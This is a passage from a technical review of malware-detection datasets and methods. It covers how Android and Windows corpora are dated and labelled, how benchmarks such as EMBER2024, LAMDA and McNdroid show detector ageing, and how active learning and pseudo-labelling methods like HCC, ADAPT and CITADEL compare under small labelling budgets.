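AndroZoo is growing more slowly than it used to. It gained about 3.8 million files in 2022 and 2.3 million in 2023, but only about 3.5 million in the next two and a half years. Its intake was also low in 2017, when it collected fewer than half a million files, which Alecci and colleagues attribute to organisational problems.

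VirusShare collects malware for Windows, Android and other systems. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) call it the largest public malware corpus they know of, with 41,680,896 files. Its operators regularly add new malware but no goodware. Family names are available online for about four fifths of the files, all from April 2019 or earlier.

### Choosing a date

A corpus can only be current if its makers know how old the samples are. Four kinds of date are in common use for Android apps:

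| Date | What happened on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compile date | The developer's tools built the app's code | Anyone can alter it, and newer tools leave it out |
| Publication date | A store published this version | Each store has its own date |
| Crawl date | AndroZoo downloaded the file | The app may be years older |
| First submission | Somebody first sent the file to VirusTotal | This can happen before or long after publication |

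Tegegn and Rubin defend using plausible compile dates, but few recent apps still have one. In November 2023, 8.7 million of AndroZoo's files had a compile date in 1980 and 7.1 million had one in 1981, together about two thirds of the archive. The project now warns in its list that the date is "mostly unusable nowadays". Even if the remaining dates are accurate, a corpus that relies on them leaves out most new apps from Google's store.

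Chow and colleagues recommend publication dates instead. Google provides the upload date of each version in its store, and AndroZoo has collected these dates since June 2020. According to AndroZoo's *Google Play Metadata*, other details in the same records describe the app on the day AndroZoo collected the record, so a version from 2020 may be listed with the app's download count from 2023.

When no publication date is available, crawl dates are a better substitute than submission dates, but not a good one. Chow and colleagues compared both with Google's upload dates for malware published between 2021 and 2023. On a scale where 1 means the monthly patterns are identical, crawl dates scored between 0.58 and 0.71 and submission dates between 0.14 and 0.23. Even after the researchers allowed for delays by shifting the patterns to fit each other as well as possible, crawl dates for 2023 were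 only 10% closer to the upload dates than random dates were.

Windows has no central store to supply publication dates, so the makers of Windows datasets generally use the date of first submission.

### The same years, sampled twice

Even with accurate compile dates, the malware available for a given period depends on when researchers collect it. Chow and colleagues showed this by rebuilding Transcendent, the dataset covering 2014 to 2018. They drew three new samples from AndroZoo as it stood in May 2025 and three more from the archive as it stood in 2019, which they reconstructed using crawl dates. All six samples had the same number of malicious apps per month as the original and used compile dates and a detection threshold of four engines.

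The two sets of samples contained different mixes of families. For 2017 and 2018, a larger share of the malware in the 2025 samples belonged to families already present in 2014. The 2025 samples also differed less from one another. A detector trained on the 2014 apps would therefore probably have appeared to age more slowly when tested on the 2025 samples.

Chow and colleagues conclude that old malware reappears. An app built in 2017 can return to circulation in 2021, and AndroZoo then adds it with its original compile date. This fits their industrial partners' reports that old malware still circulates. However, AndroZoo may have been slow to find some apps that had been available all along, and the experiment cannot separate late discovery from reappearance. Either way, other researchers need more than the description "AndroZoo apps from 2014 to 2018" to reconstruct a dataset. They also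 need to know when its creators took the sample, or exactly which files they chose.

### Fresh samples and settled labels

Few or no antivirus engines may flag a new malicious file on the day it appears. Joyce and colleagues' EMBER2024 dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that no engine flagged when they were first submitted to VirusTotal, but that five or more engines flagged at least 30 days later. If the researchers had labelled everything on the first day, they would have counted all 6,315 as goodware. They had to wait to label these files correctly, but waiting also makes a corpus older by the time it is released.

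There is no standard time to wait for labels to settle. In the papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, authors who waited at all did so for between ten days and more than two years. Joyce and colleagues retrieved each file's results again at least 90 days after its first submission, and made sure that every apparently harmless file had been scanned at least 30 days after submission. Chow and colleagues allow a year, so the sample they published in 2025 ends in 2023.

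Zhu and colleagues' own results are less reassuring about individual engines. In their year of daily scans, only 9% of the 14,423 Windows files kept the same verdict from every engine from day 50 until the end, and the share hardly rose over the following months. Two thirds of all verdict changes coincided with an engine update. Another 15% occurred when neither the engine's version nor its update date had changed.

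Combining the engines' verdicts made the labels much steadier, provided the threshold was neither very low nor very high:

| Engines required to call a file malware | Files whose label changed at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the share below 10%. With a threshold of one, a brief mistake by a single engine changes the label, while a threshold of 50 requires most engines to keep agreeing. A moderate threshold therefore removes most of the instability without a long wait, and the main reason to wait is to give engines time to recognise new malware. Zhu and colleagues add that a steady label can still be wrong.

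Goodware labels are less stable because the usual rule for them is stricter. Kan and colleagues, and later Joyce and colleagues, accept a file as harmless only if no engine flags it. In Zhu and colleagues' study, at least one engine later flagged about 81% of the files that none had flagged on the first day. The day of the scan therefore partly determines which harmless files enter a corpus. Scanning a file on three consecutive days can reveal a verdict that an engine reverses the next day. When Zhu and colleagues ignored such reversals, the share of files whose label changed at a threshold of one flag fell from 41.6% to 14.3%.

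### Removing duplicates and choosing a sample

Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates with TLSH, a file fingerprint that changes only slightly when the file does. They went through each week's files in random order and discarded any file whose fingerprint was very close to that of a file they had already kept. They compared files only within the same week, so near-duplicates from different weeks can remain, including some split between the training and test sets.

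The next decision is how many samples to keep. Chow and colleagues' method, STAS, starts from a calculation like the one behind an opinion poll. To estimate what share *p* of all apps has some property, with a margin of error *e*, researchers need about n₀ apps from a very large population, or n from a population of N:

n₀ = z² · p(1 − p) / e²

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

The value of z depends on the chosen confidence level. For 95% confidence z is 1.96, so estimating a share of one half to within one percentage point takes 9,604 apps. Checking 12 properties at once makes it more likely that at least one estimate will be off by more than that margin, and a standard correction raises z to about 2.87 and n₀ to about 20,500. If only 30,000 such apps exist, about 12,200 are enough. The margin and population are invented for this example.

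STAS has three steps:

1. Choose the period, market, kind of date and detection threshold. Chow and colleagues chose 2021 to 2023, Google Play, upload dates and two engines.
2. Calculate the minimum sample separately for malware and goodware, based on the apps' size, year and use of ten permissions. This gave 19,645 malicious and 26,946 harmless apps.
3. Add goodware until the class ratio is realistic. For 10% malware, this meant 9 × 19,645 = 176,805 harmless apps.

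The resulting dataset, Hypercube, has 196,450 apps. The separate calculation for malware avoids the shortage in the uniform sample, which had only 206 malicious apps. STAS also gave consistent results, with Drebin's average score matching to two decimal places on three independently drawn samples.

Researchers can repeat the procedure for a later period and change the ratio if malware becomes more or less common. The calculation ensures that the sample matches the store in size, year and permissions, but not in malware families or packing.

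### Four dated benchmarks

Most researchers use a ready-made benchmark instead of sampling a repository themselves. The table compares four benchmarks whose samples have dates. Yang and colleagues created BODMAS, and Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) created LAMDA.

| | BODMAS (2021) | EMBER2024 (2025) | LAMDA (2025) | McNdroid (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Windows | Windows, Android, Linux, PDF | Android | Android |
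| Samples | 134,435 | 3,238,315 | 1,008,381 | 858,859 |
| Period | August 2019–September 2020 | September 2023–December 2024 | 2013–2025, without 2015 | 2013–2025, without 2015 |
| Malware label | A security company's database | At least 5 unrelated engines | At least 4 engines | At least 4 engines |
| Goodware label | The same company's database | No engines | No engines | No engines |
| Released | Malware files, features for all samples | Features, fingerprints, code | Features, fingerprints, code | Three kinds of features, code |

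BODMAS is now mainly of historical interest. It was meant to update the public Windows collections, most of which ended between 2017 and 2019. The BODMAS paper measured drift with a detector trained on the original EMBER dataset, from 2017 and 2018. The detector's F1 score was 98.6% on EMBER's own files, 94.9% on BODMAS files from October 2019 and 92.1% on those from September 2020.

Yang and colleagues then trained a second detector on only the first month of BODMAS. It outperformed the EMBER detector in every later month, despite training on fewer than 5,000 malicious programs compared with EMBER's 800,000. Newer data may not be the only reason, because the second detector's training and test files came from the same company, while EMBER's files came from elsewhere. The second detector's training data also had mismatched dates. BODMAS's harmless programs go back to 2007, and the published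 monthly counts imply that about 17,600 of them, spanning almost 13 years, were combined with one month of malware.

EMBER2024 has the same number of files from each of 64 weeks. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the other 12. It caught 94.5% of the malware while flagging 1% of the goodware, and they conclude that a few weeks of drift do little harm. Malware from 75 families that were absent from the training data was harder to detect. A score that combines precision and recall across all alarm thresholds was 0.90 for these families, compared with more than 0.99 for the ordinary test set. Part of this drop occurs because malware makes up less than 1% of the new-family test set but half of the ordinary one.

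LAMDA and McNdroid cover a much longer period and show much larger losses. The table gives F1 scores for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. LAMDA has only static features, while McNdroid also has dynamic features, taken from VirusTotal's sandbox reports, and features based on which functions call one another.

| Test apps | LAMDA | McNdroid, static | McNdroid, dynamic | McNdroid, function calls | McNdroid, best combination |
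|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 97.5% | 91.6% | 85.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Soon afterwards | 59.5% | 40.3% | 34.7% | 32.6% | 39.7% |
| Much later | 47.2% | 35.7% | 25.3% | 29.8% | 47.9% |

Combining features seems to help most with the latest apps. However, the last column shows the best combination for each row, which nobody could have known in advance.

In LAMDA, the training apps are from 2013 and 2014, "soon afterwards" means 2016 and 2017, and "much later" means 2018 to 2025. The share of malware that the detector missed rose from 1.7% to 50.5% and then to 64.1%, while false alarms fell slightly. These figures average very different years, and some years in the last period have hardly any malware. For 2025, LAMDA has 44,640 harmless apps and 23 malicious ones. At its average false alarm rate of 1.3%, the detector would flag about 580 of the harmless apps. Even if it caught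 all 23 malicious apps, its F1 score would be about 7%. The low average F1 score for the last period therefore partly reflects a shortage of malware.

Some of the apparent drift may also come from how AndroZoo collected the apps. Haque and colleagues say they used submission dates from its records, while Chow and colleagues describe LAMDA's dates as crawl dates. Haque and colleagues left out 2015 because they found no valid entries for it, but other researchers have taken many apps with compile dates in 2015 from the same archive, so the gap probably comes from the kind of date used. Detection dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017. If LAMDA's dates are crawl dates, its 2017 apps come from the year in which AndroZoo collected very little, and they may be an unusual mix.

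Both Android benchmarks also leave out apps that the researchers' tools could not process. McNdroid started with about 1.5 million apps and kept the 858,859 for which all three kinds of features could be obtained. Some malware authors deliberately make their apps hard to analyze; Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, a trojan that obfuscates its manifest. The most heavily disguised malware is therefore probably the most likely to be missing.

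### What researchers may download and share

Access rules limit how quickly anyone can refresh a corpus. AndroZoo's *Access Conditions* require applicants to write from a research institution's email address and to have a permanent staff member agree to the terms. Users may not use the apps commercially or pass them on without permission. An access key expires after six months or 500,000 downloads, which is less than half the number of apps a project the size of LAMDA needs. Anyone who needs more must apply again and explain why.

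VirusShare admits users by invitation only and forbids automated scraping and excessive downloading. MalwareBazaar is free and more open. In *Introducing MalwareBazaar*, abuse.ch's founder complains that samples mentioned in security reports are often behind registration forms, daily limits or paid subscriptions. MalwareBazaar still limits individual downloads to 2,000 files a day because of network charges, according to abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, but it provides hourly and daily batches for people who need more.

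Harmless software can be harder to share than malware because of copyright. Yang and colleagues released the malicious programs in BODMAS but only the features of the harmless ones. Joyce and colleagues could not release any of EMBER2024's original files, so they published code that lets users with an access key download them from VirusTotal. AndroZoo's maintainers ask researchers to publish lists of the apps they used so others can fetch the same files.

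A dataset that contains only features is easy to distribute, but it can also become outdated because nobody can extract new kinds of features from it and because the extraction software ages. The first two versions of EMBER's features depended on old releases of a software library that became harder to install, so people had trouble converting new files into the same format. EMBER2024 uses a different library, and its makers have published their collection and labelling code because they expect the dataset to become outdated.

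The choice of features also affects whether researchers can extend a dataset. McNdroid uses static features selected only from 2013 training apps, so that no information from later years could reach the detector. This makes for a fair test of ageing, but a 2013 feature list is less suitable for training a detector for use today. Haque and colleagues selected LAMDA's features from training apps of every year. They also released the full list of 9.69 million features they started with, so that others can add new apps in the same format.

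### The shortage of recent Android malware

Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless apps from each year. They came close for most years up to 2022, but then the malware ran out:

| Year | Malicious apps | Harmless apps |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35,627 | 45,528 |
| 2022 | 41,648 | 44,768 |
| 2023 | 7,892 | 46,462 |
| 2024 | 794 | 47,633 |
| 2025 | 23 | 44,640 |

LAMDA came out during 2025, so its last year is incomplete. But Tegegn and Rubin also ran short of recent samples, with fewer than 100 usable malicious apps per year from 2024 onward. Haque and colleagues attribute their shortage to the limited number of recent samples in AndroZoo and to their requirement that at least four antivirus engines flag an app.

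Android malware has not become that rare. EMBER2024 includes 2,000 malicious Android apps from every week between September 2023 and December 2024, 128,000 in total, even though its threshold of five engines is stricter than LAMDA's. These apps came from files that people submitted to VirusTotal. AndroZoo gets most of its apps from stores, which remove malware, and it can no longer collect any from Anzhi.

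EMBER2024 solves only part of the problem, because its Android features are general ones, such as file size, text patterns and the frequency of each byte value. It does not record permissions or function calls separately. Researchers who want to retrain a detector like Drebin therefore need the apps themselves, which requires access to VirusTotal's files. They could then get both malware and goodware from VirusTotal, since EMBER2024 also lists 2,000 harmless Android apps a week.

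Some of the missing malware may already be in AndroZoo, among the recent apps that Haque and colleagues discarded because only one to three engines had flagged them. Rescanning AndroZoo's apps from 2023 to 2025 would show how much of the shortage comes from delayed labelling.

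## How can a detector be updated when only a few new samples can be labelled?

Retraining on recent apps can restore much of a detector's lost accuracy, but somebody has to label those apps first. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 300,000 new malicious Android samples a month. A company that can check 80 samples a day can check about 1,600 in a month of 20 working days, or roughly half a percent of the new malware, and it also has harmless apps to check.

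The usual method is active learning, in which an analyst labels only the new samples chosen to improve the retrained detector most. *Trident* (2026) calls it the predominant technique for countering concept drift, but says it is costly because it still needs experts. Most of the Android experiments below allow 50 to 400 labels a month, which the same company could produce in five days or less.

### One month of active learning

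Suppose a company has a detector trained on apps from 2025, and its analyst has time to label two new apps a month. Four apps arrive in January 2026. The detector gives each one a probability f(x) of being malware, and the simplest measure of its uncertainty is:

U(x) = 1 − max(f(x), 1 − f(x))

| New app | f(x) | U(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Torch | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Puzzle game | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Banking app | 0.10 | 0.10 |
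| Wallpaper app | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The monthly cycle has five steps:

1. The detector scores all the new apps.
2. The software ranks them by uncertainty and picks the top two, here the puzzle game and the wallpaper app.
3. The analyst labels both.
4. The company adds them to the training set.
5. It retrains the detector, uses it on February's apps and starts again.

Near-duplicates can waste the labelling budget. If the puzzle game arrived in 50 re-signed copies, all 50 would have the same uncertainty, and the analyst might label nothing else for months. Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi point out in *R+R* that software can avoid this by reusing the label of a sample an analyst has already checked.

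### Uncertain samples and unfamiliar samples

A detector can also be confident and wrong. The banking app might belong to a new malware family whose identifying strings have no weight in the model. It would get a low score and a low uncertainty, so the analyst would not see it. Drift detectors try to catch such cases by flagging samples unlike the training data.

One of them, CADE, turns each app into a point in space, with apps of the same family close together, and measures how far a new app is from the centre of the nearest known family. Another, Transcendent (which shares its name with the dataset), checks how typical an app is of the class the detector assigned it to. Suppose the detector classifies an app as malware, and only 20 of 1,000 malicious training samples fit in with the rest at least as badly as this app does. The app's credibility is then 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, so it probably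 isn't like any malware the detector was trained on.

A company can use such a score to reject unfamiliar samples, which means withholding the detector's verdict and sending the samples to an analyst. This prevents some mistakes immediately, but each rejected sample adds to the analyst's queue. The detector improves only if the company retrains it on the analyst's labels.

In most tests, drift detectors have been worse at choosing which samples to label than plain uncertainty, which selects the samples the classifier is least sure about. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, compared uncertainty with the drift detector CADE, using a support vector machine and 200 labels a month. On apps from July 2020 to December 2021, the F1 score was 70.2% with uncertainty and 59.1% with CADE. On apps from 2013 to 2018, it was 88.5% with uncertainty and 84.5%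 with CADE. They found that CADE's approach has trouble when most apps are harmless. In their example, it placed about half the samples of a new malware family among or near the harmless apps.

Choosing samples by uncertainty also has a weakness when very few can be labelled. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of choosing samples, using Android apps and EMBER's Windows programs. The table shows F1 scores with the false alarm rate fixed at 1%. BADGE selects samples that are uncertain and differ from one another.

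| Share of new samples labelled | How they chose them | Android, support vector machine | Windows, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No retraining | 80.0% | 66.3% |
| 1% | At random | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| 1% | By uncertainty | 80.9% | 68.3% |
| 1% | BADGE | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| 10% | At random | 81.6% | 86.5% |
| 10% | By uncertainty | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| 10% | BADGE | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| All | – | 85.4% | 91.4% |

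Labelling a tenth of the samples was about as good as labelling all of them. But at 1%, choosing the most uncertain samples did much worse on Windows than choosing at random, probably because those samples were not representative of the rest. Labelling a tenth is also a lot of work. EMBER has 1.5 million labelled programs from two releases, so 10% is roughly 6,000 a month.

Malware authors may also try to deceive the drift detector. In August 2026, Yang, Lie and Papernot reported in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that changes which make malware look harmless to a classifier can make it look more unusual to a drift detector, depending on the detector's design. A company that uses both may therefore catch some samples that would fool the classifier alone. The experiments tested deliberate attacks, so they do not measure how well drift detectors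 choose samples to label in ordinary use.

### Chen, Ding and Wagner's method

Chen, Ding and Wagner built a detector that takes both uncertainty and similarity into account. It is the HCC model that was generally the best of the five in Chow and colleagues' tests. A neural network turns each app into a point, and its training penalises three things, where m is a fixed distance:

- any distance between two samples of the same malware family;
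- a distance of more than m between two harmless apps, or between malware from different families;
- a distance of less than 2m between a malicious app and a harmless one.

If m is 10, a malicious and a harmless app that are 14 apart add a penalty of 2m − 14 = 6, while a pair 25 apart adds nothing. The network learns to keep all malware in one region, so a new malware family is more likely to land there than among the harmless apps.

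To choose which new apps the analyst will label, the software treats the detector's prediction for each app as correct and calculates the penalty against the most similar training apps. If those neighbours include both malicious and harmless apps, the penalty is high whatever the prediction, and the software sends the app to the analyst.

On the apps from 2013 to 2018, a detector that nobody updated missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14%, while HCC missed 9% and raised fewer false alarms. Chen, Ding and Wagner also report that HCC needs only an eighth as many labels, because it reached an F1 of 89% with 50 a month and the best alternative needed 400. But the support vector machine scored 87.7% with 50 labels, so most users would hardly notice the improvement from the other 350.

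### Keeping, down-weighting and dropping old samples

Chen, Ding and Wagner started with 30,533 labelled apps from 2012. Labelling 50 new apps a month adds 600 in a year, about 2% of the total, so a model retrained from scratch on all the data may learn little from them. For neural networks, the researchers found that continuing to train the existing model, which gives the newest samples more influence, worked better than retraining from scratch.

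An antivirus company that receives hundreds of thousands of files a day can't keep retraining on all of them. It can instead use a sliding window, which keeps only the samples from, say, the last two years. This limits the computation needed for retraining and removes old samples whose features no longer indicate the same label.

An updated detector may stop recognising malware that is still in circulation. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* calls this security regression and reports that it affects up to 3–6% of malware after an update. The paper's training method roughly halves this regression.

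There is little direct evidence on when to drop samples. Chen, Ding and Wagner left the question out of their study, and Minnei and colleagues kept every sample because their datasets were small enough to allow it. Until there is better evidence, it is probably safest to keep old samples while training remains practical and to give new ones more weight. If some samples have to go, it makes sense to drop near-duplicates first and keep a few samples of each old family.

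### How wrong pseudo-labels feed back

Active learning leaves most of each month's samples unlabelled. Pseudo-labelling uses these samples by retraining the model on its own predicted labels, normally only the high-confidence ones.

A detector that retrains on its own labels may reinforce its mistakes. The second version of the invented wallpaper app, which steals banking passwords, scored −0.3 and passed as harmless. Suppose 300 similar apps arrive in a month and the detector labels them all as goodware with high confidence. After retraining, it treats the strings they share as signs of a harmless app. Next month's versions score even lower, so the detector accepts more wrong labels with more confidence. If an analyst labelled ten of the 300 correctly, the training set would still contain 290 wrong labels.

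This happened to DroidEvolver, an Android detector designed to update itself without human labels. According to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi), later researchers found that its accuracy dropped suddenly when they tested it with a realistic share of malware. An improved version lasted longer but also deteriorated quickly when it relied on pseudo-labels alone.

ADAPT is their attempt to prevent this. It sets a separate confidence threshold for each class and adjusts both every month:

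new threshold = λ × average confidence this month + (1 − λ) × base threshold

If λ is 0.5, the base threshold is 0.70 and the average confidence is 0.80, the new threshold is 0.75. The base thresholds for harmless and malicious labels are deliberately different. In one Android test with XGBoost, the detector needed 97% confidence to label an app harmless but only 70% to label it malicious. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi reason that malware authors try to make their apps look harmless, while ordinary developers have no reason to make theirs look malicious. ADAPT also trains on altered and blended copies of samples, partly to reduce the model's overconfidence.

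The table gives XGBoost's F1 scores on two Android datasets, both without duplicates.

| How they updated the detector | Apps from 2013–2018 | Apps from 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Pseudo-labels only (ADAPT) | 73.2% | 57.1% |
| 50 correct labels a month, chosen at random | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| 50 correct labels a month, chosen by uncertainty | 88.7% | 81.3% |
| The same 50 a month plus ADAPT | 89.4% | 81.7% |

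Pseudo-labels helped, but labelling even 50 randomly chosen apps a month helped more, and labelling 50 well-chosen ones helped far more. Adding ADAPT to active learning raised F1 by less than a point. On the older apps, it reduced the share of missed malware from 15.8% to 9.6% but more than doubled the false alarm rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%. Many of the pseudo-labels for malware were wrong, and these errors became more common after about four years.

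Minnei and colleagues tried simpler pseudo-labelling without ADAPT's protections, and every version had a lower F1 than a model they never retrained. On Windows, F1 fell from 66.3% to between 54.6% and 60.9%. The choice of model also matters. On EMBER, ADAPT raised XGBoost's F1 from 92.3% to 93.5% but did not improve a random forest's.

Pseudo-labels, which the model assigns itself, were more useful after an analyst had corrected the model. Minnei and colleagues labelled a few samples, retrained the model, and then let it label some of the rest. This combination beat active learning alone, especially when analysts labelled less than 2% of the samples. When they labelled more, pseudo-labels added little, and wrong ones could cancel out the gain.

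### CITADEL

CITADEL also combines the two methods. For each unlabelled app, it makes one copy with about 1% of the features switched on or off at random and another with about 5% switched. If the detector is at least 95% confident about the first copy, CITADEL trains it to give the same answer for the second. This keeps the detector from depending too heavily on any one feature, which should help when malware authors change a few of them.

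CITADEL chooses samples for the analyst by adding three numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − margin) + distance + (1 − confidence)

Confidence is the probability of the more likely class, margin is the gap between the two classes' probabilities, and distance is how far the app is from the nearest labelled one. With only two classes, margin is always 2 × confidence − 1, so confidence and margin are identical after scaling, and the score in effect counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

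Haque and colleagues tested the parts of CITADEL's selection score separately, with 400 labels a month. On the apps from 2013 to 2018, F1 was 79.9% with random choice, 92.3% with margin alone, 92.1% with distance alone and 93.0% with the full score. Either margin or distance alone therefore gave most of the gain over random choice. Distance did much better than it did with CADE, perhaps because CITADEL measures it to the nearest labelled app rather than to the centre of a group. A new app can be far from the centre of its family but close to one known member.

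CITADEL beat HCC at every number of labels tested. With 400 labels a month, CITADEL had an F1 of 93.5% and HCC 92.4% on the apps from 2013 to 2018. On those from 2020 and 2021, CITADEL had 82.7% and HCC 75.5%. One round of training and retraining on 100,000 samples took CITADEL 96 seconds and HCC 2,312 seconds.

The reported lead was much larger on LAMDA, the 12-year benchmark, at 77.7% against 43.0%, but that comparison looks unreliable. HCC reportedly flagged about 90% of harmless apps there after updates, compared with 1.7% without them. Correct new labels should not cause such an increase in a working detector, so either the training failed or the table has the two error rates in the wrong columns.

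### Do well-tuned simple models do as well?

In *R+R*, Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi ran HCC's published code five times, changing only the random starting values. HCC's average F1 on the apps from 2020 and 2021 ranged from 68.7% to 79.3%. One method can therefore look better than another by luck in a single run.

*R+R* then removed duplicates, gave six models the same number of tuning attempts, and retrained each one every month. XGBoost had the highest average F1 on both datasets, with budgets of both 50 and 100 labels. Chen, Ding and Wagner had found boosted trees much weaker, but they had allowed at most 100 rounds of training, while *R+R* allowed up to 400. Unlike HCC, XGBoost also doesn't need the analyst to name each sample's family.

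"Simple" mostly means XGBoost here. The random forest and the support vector machine both did worse than HCC on the newer apps, though the random forest did slightly better than HCC on the older ones.

The table compares F1 scores at 50 labels a month.

| Method | Tested by | Duplicates | Apps from 2013–2018 | Apps from 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCC | Chen, Ding and Wagner | Kept | 89.2% | 79.9% |
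| HCC | Haque and colleagues | Kept | 89.2% | 69.5% |
| HCC | Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi | Removed | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Boosted trees | Haque and colleagues | Kept | 77.8% | 58.9% |
| CITADEL | Haque and colleagues | Kept | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| XGBoost | Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi | Removed | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| XGBoost with ADAPT | Alam, Piplai and Rastogi | Removed | 89.4% | 81.7% |

The newer methods have not been shown to clearly outperform the tuned XGBoost in *R+R*. The boosted trees in CITADEL's own evaluation scored 22 points lower on the newer apps than that XGBoost did. With 100 labels a month, the tuned XGBoost reached 82.5% on those apps, about the same as CITADEL with 400 a month. CITADEL was slightly ahead on the older apps. These comparisons are rough because only one team removed duplicates.

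ADAPT, which shares two authors with *R+R*, starts from a tuned XGBoost and improves on it by less than a point. *SEED* (2026), another method that learns from unlabelled samples, beats CADE at budgets from 50 to 250 labels, but its comparison across budgets includes no boosted trees. A fair test would run a tuned XGBoost on the same data as CITADEL, including LAMDA. Until then, a company with a small labelling budget has good reason to try XGBoost with uncertainty sampling first.

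### What the tests leave out

Chen, Ding and Wagner simulated the analyst in their experiments. Whenever their method selected an app for labelling, they supplied a label based on VirusTotal's later verdicts and treated it as correct. *R+R*, *ADAPT* and *CITADEL* reuse their data. The simulated analyst answers immediately and with hindsight, while a real one has to judge a new app before the antivirus engines agree. If labels take two months to arrive, the detector used in March has not yet been trained on February's malware.

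Real analysts also make mistakes, and active learning sends them the apps that are hardest to judge. With only 50 new labels a month, a few errors could matter a great deal. Setting the budget as a number of labels also leaves out how long each sample takes to check. If each of 50 difficult programs took the ten hours that an expert can need for malicious Windows software, the month's labels would take 500 hours, which is about a month of full-time work for three people.

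The datasets also leave out greyware. In Chen, Ding and Wagner's dataset of apps from 2019 to 2021, each malicious app had been flagged by more than 15 antivirus engines and each harmless app by none. The experiment therefore omits apps flagged by 1 to 15 engines, which are the ones a company would most want an analyst to review.

Analysts can label only samples that somebody has collected. Spyware sent to a few victims by private link may never reach an app store or VirusTotal. If it doesn't, no selection method can pick it, and its family will be missing from the training set however many samples analysts can label.
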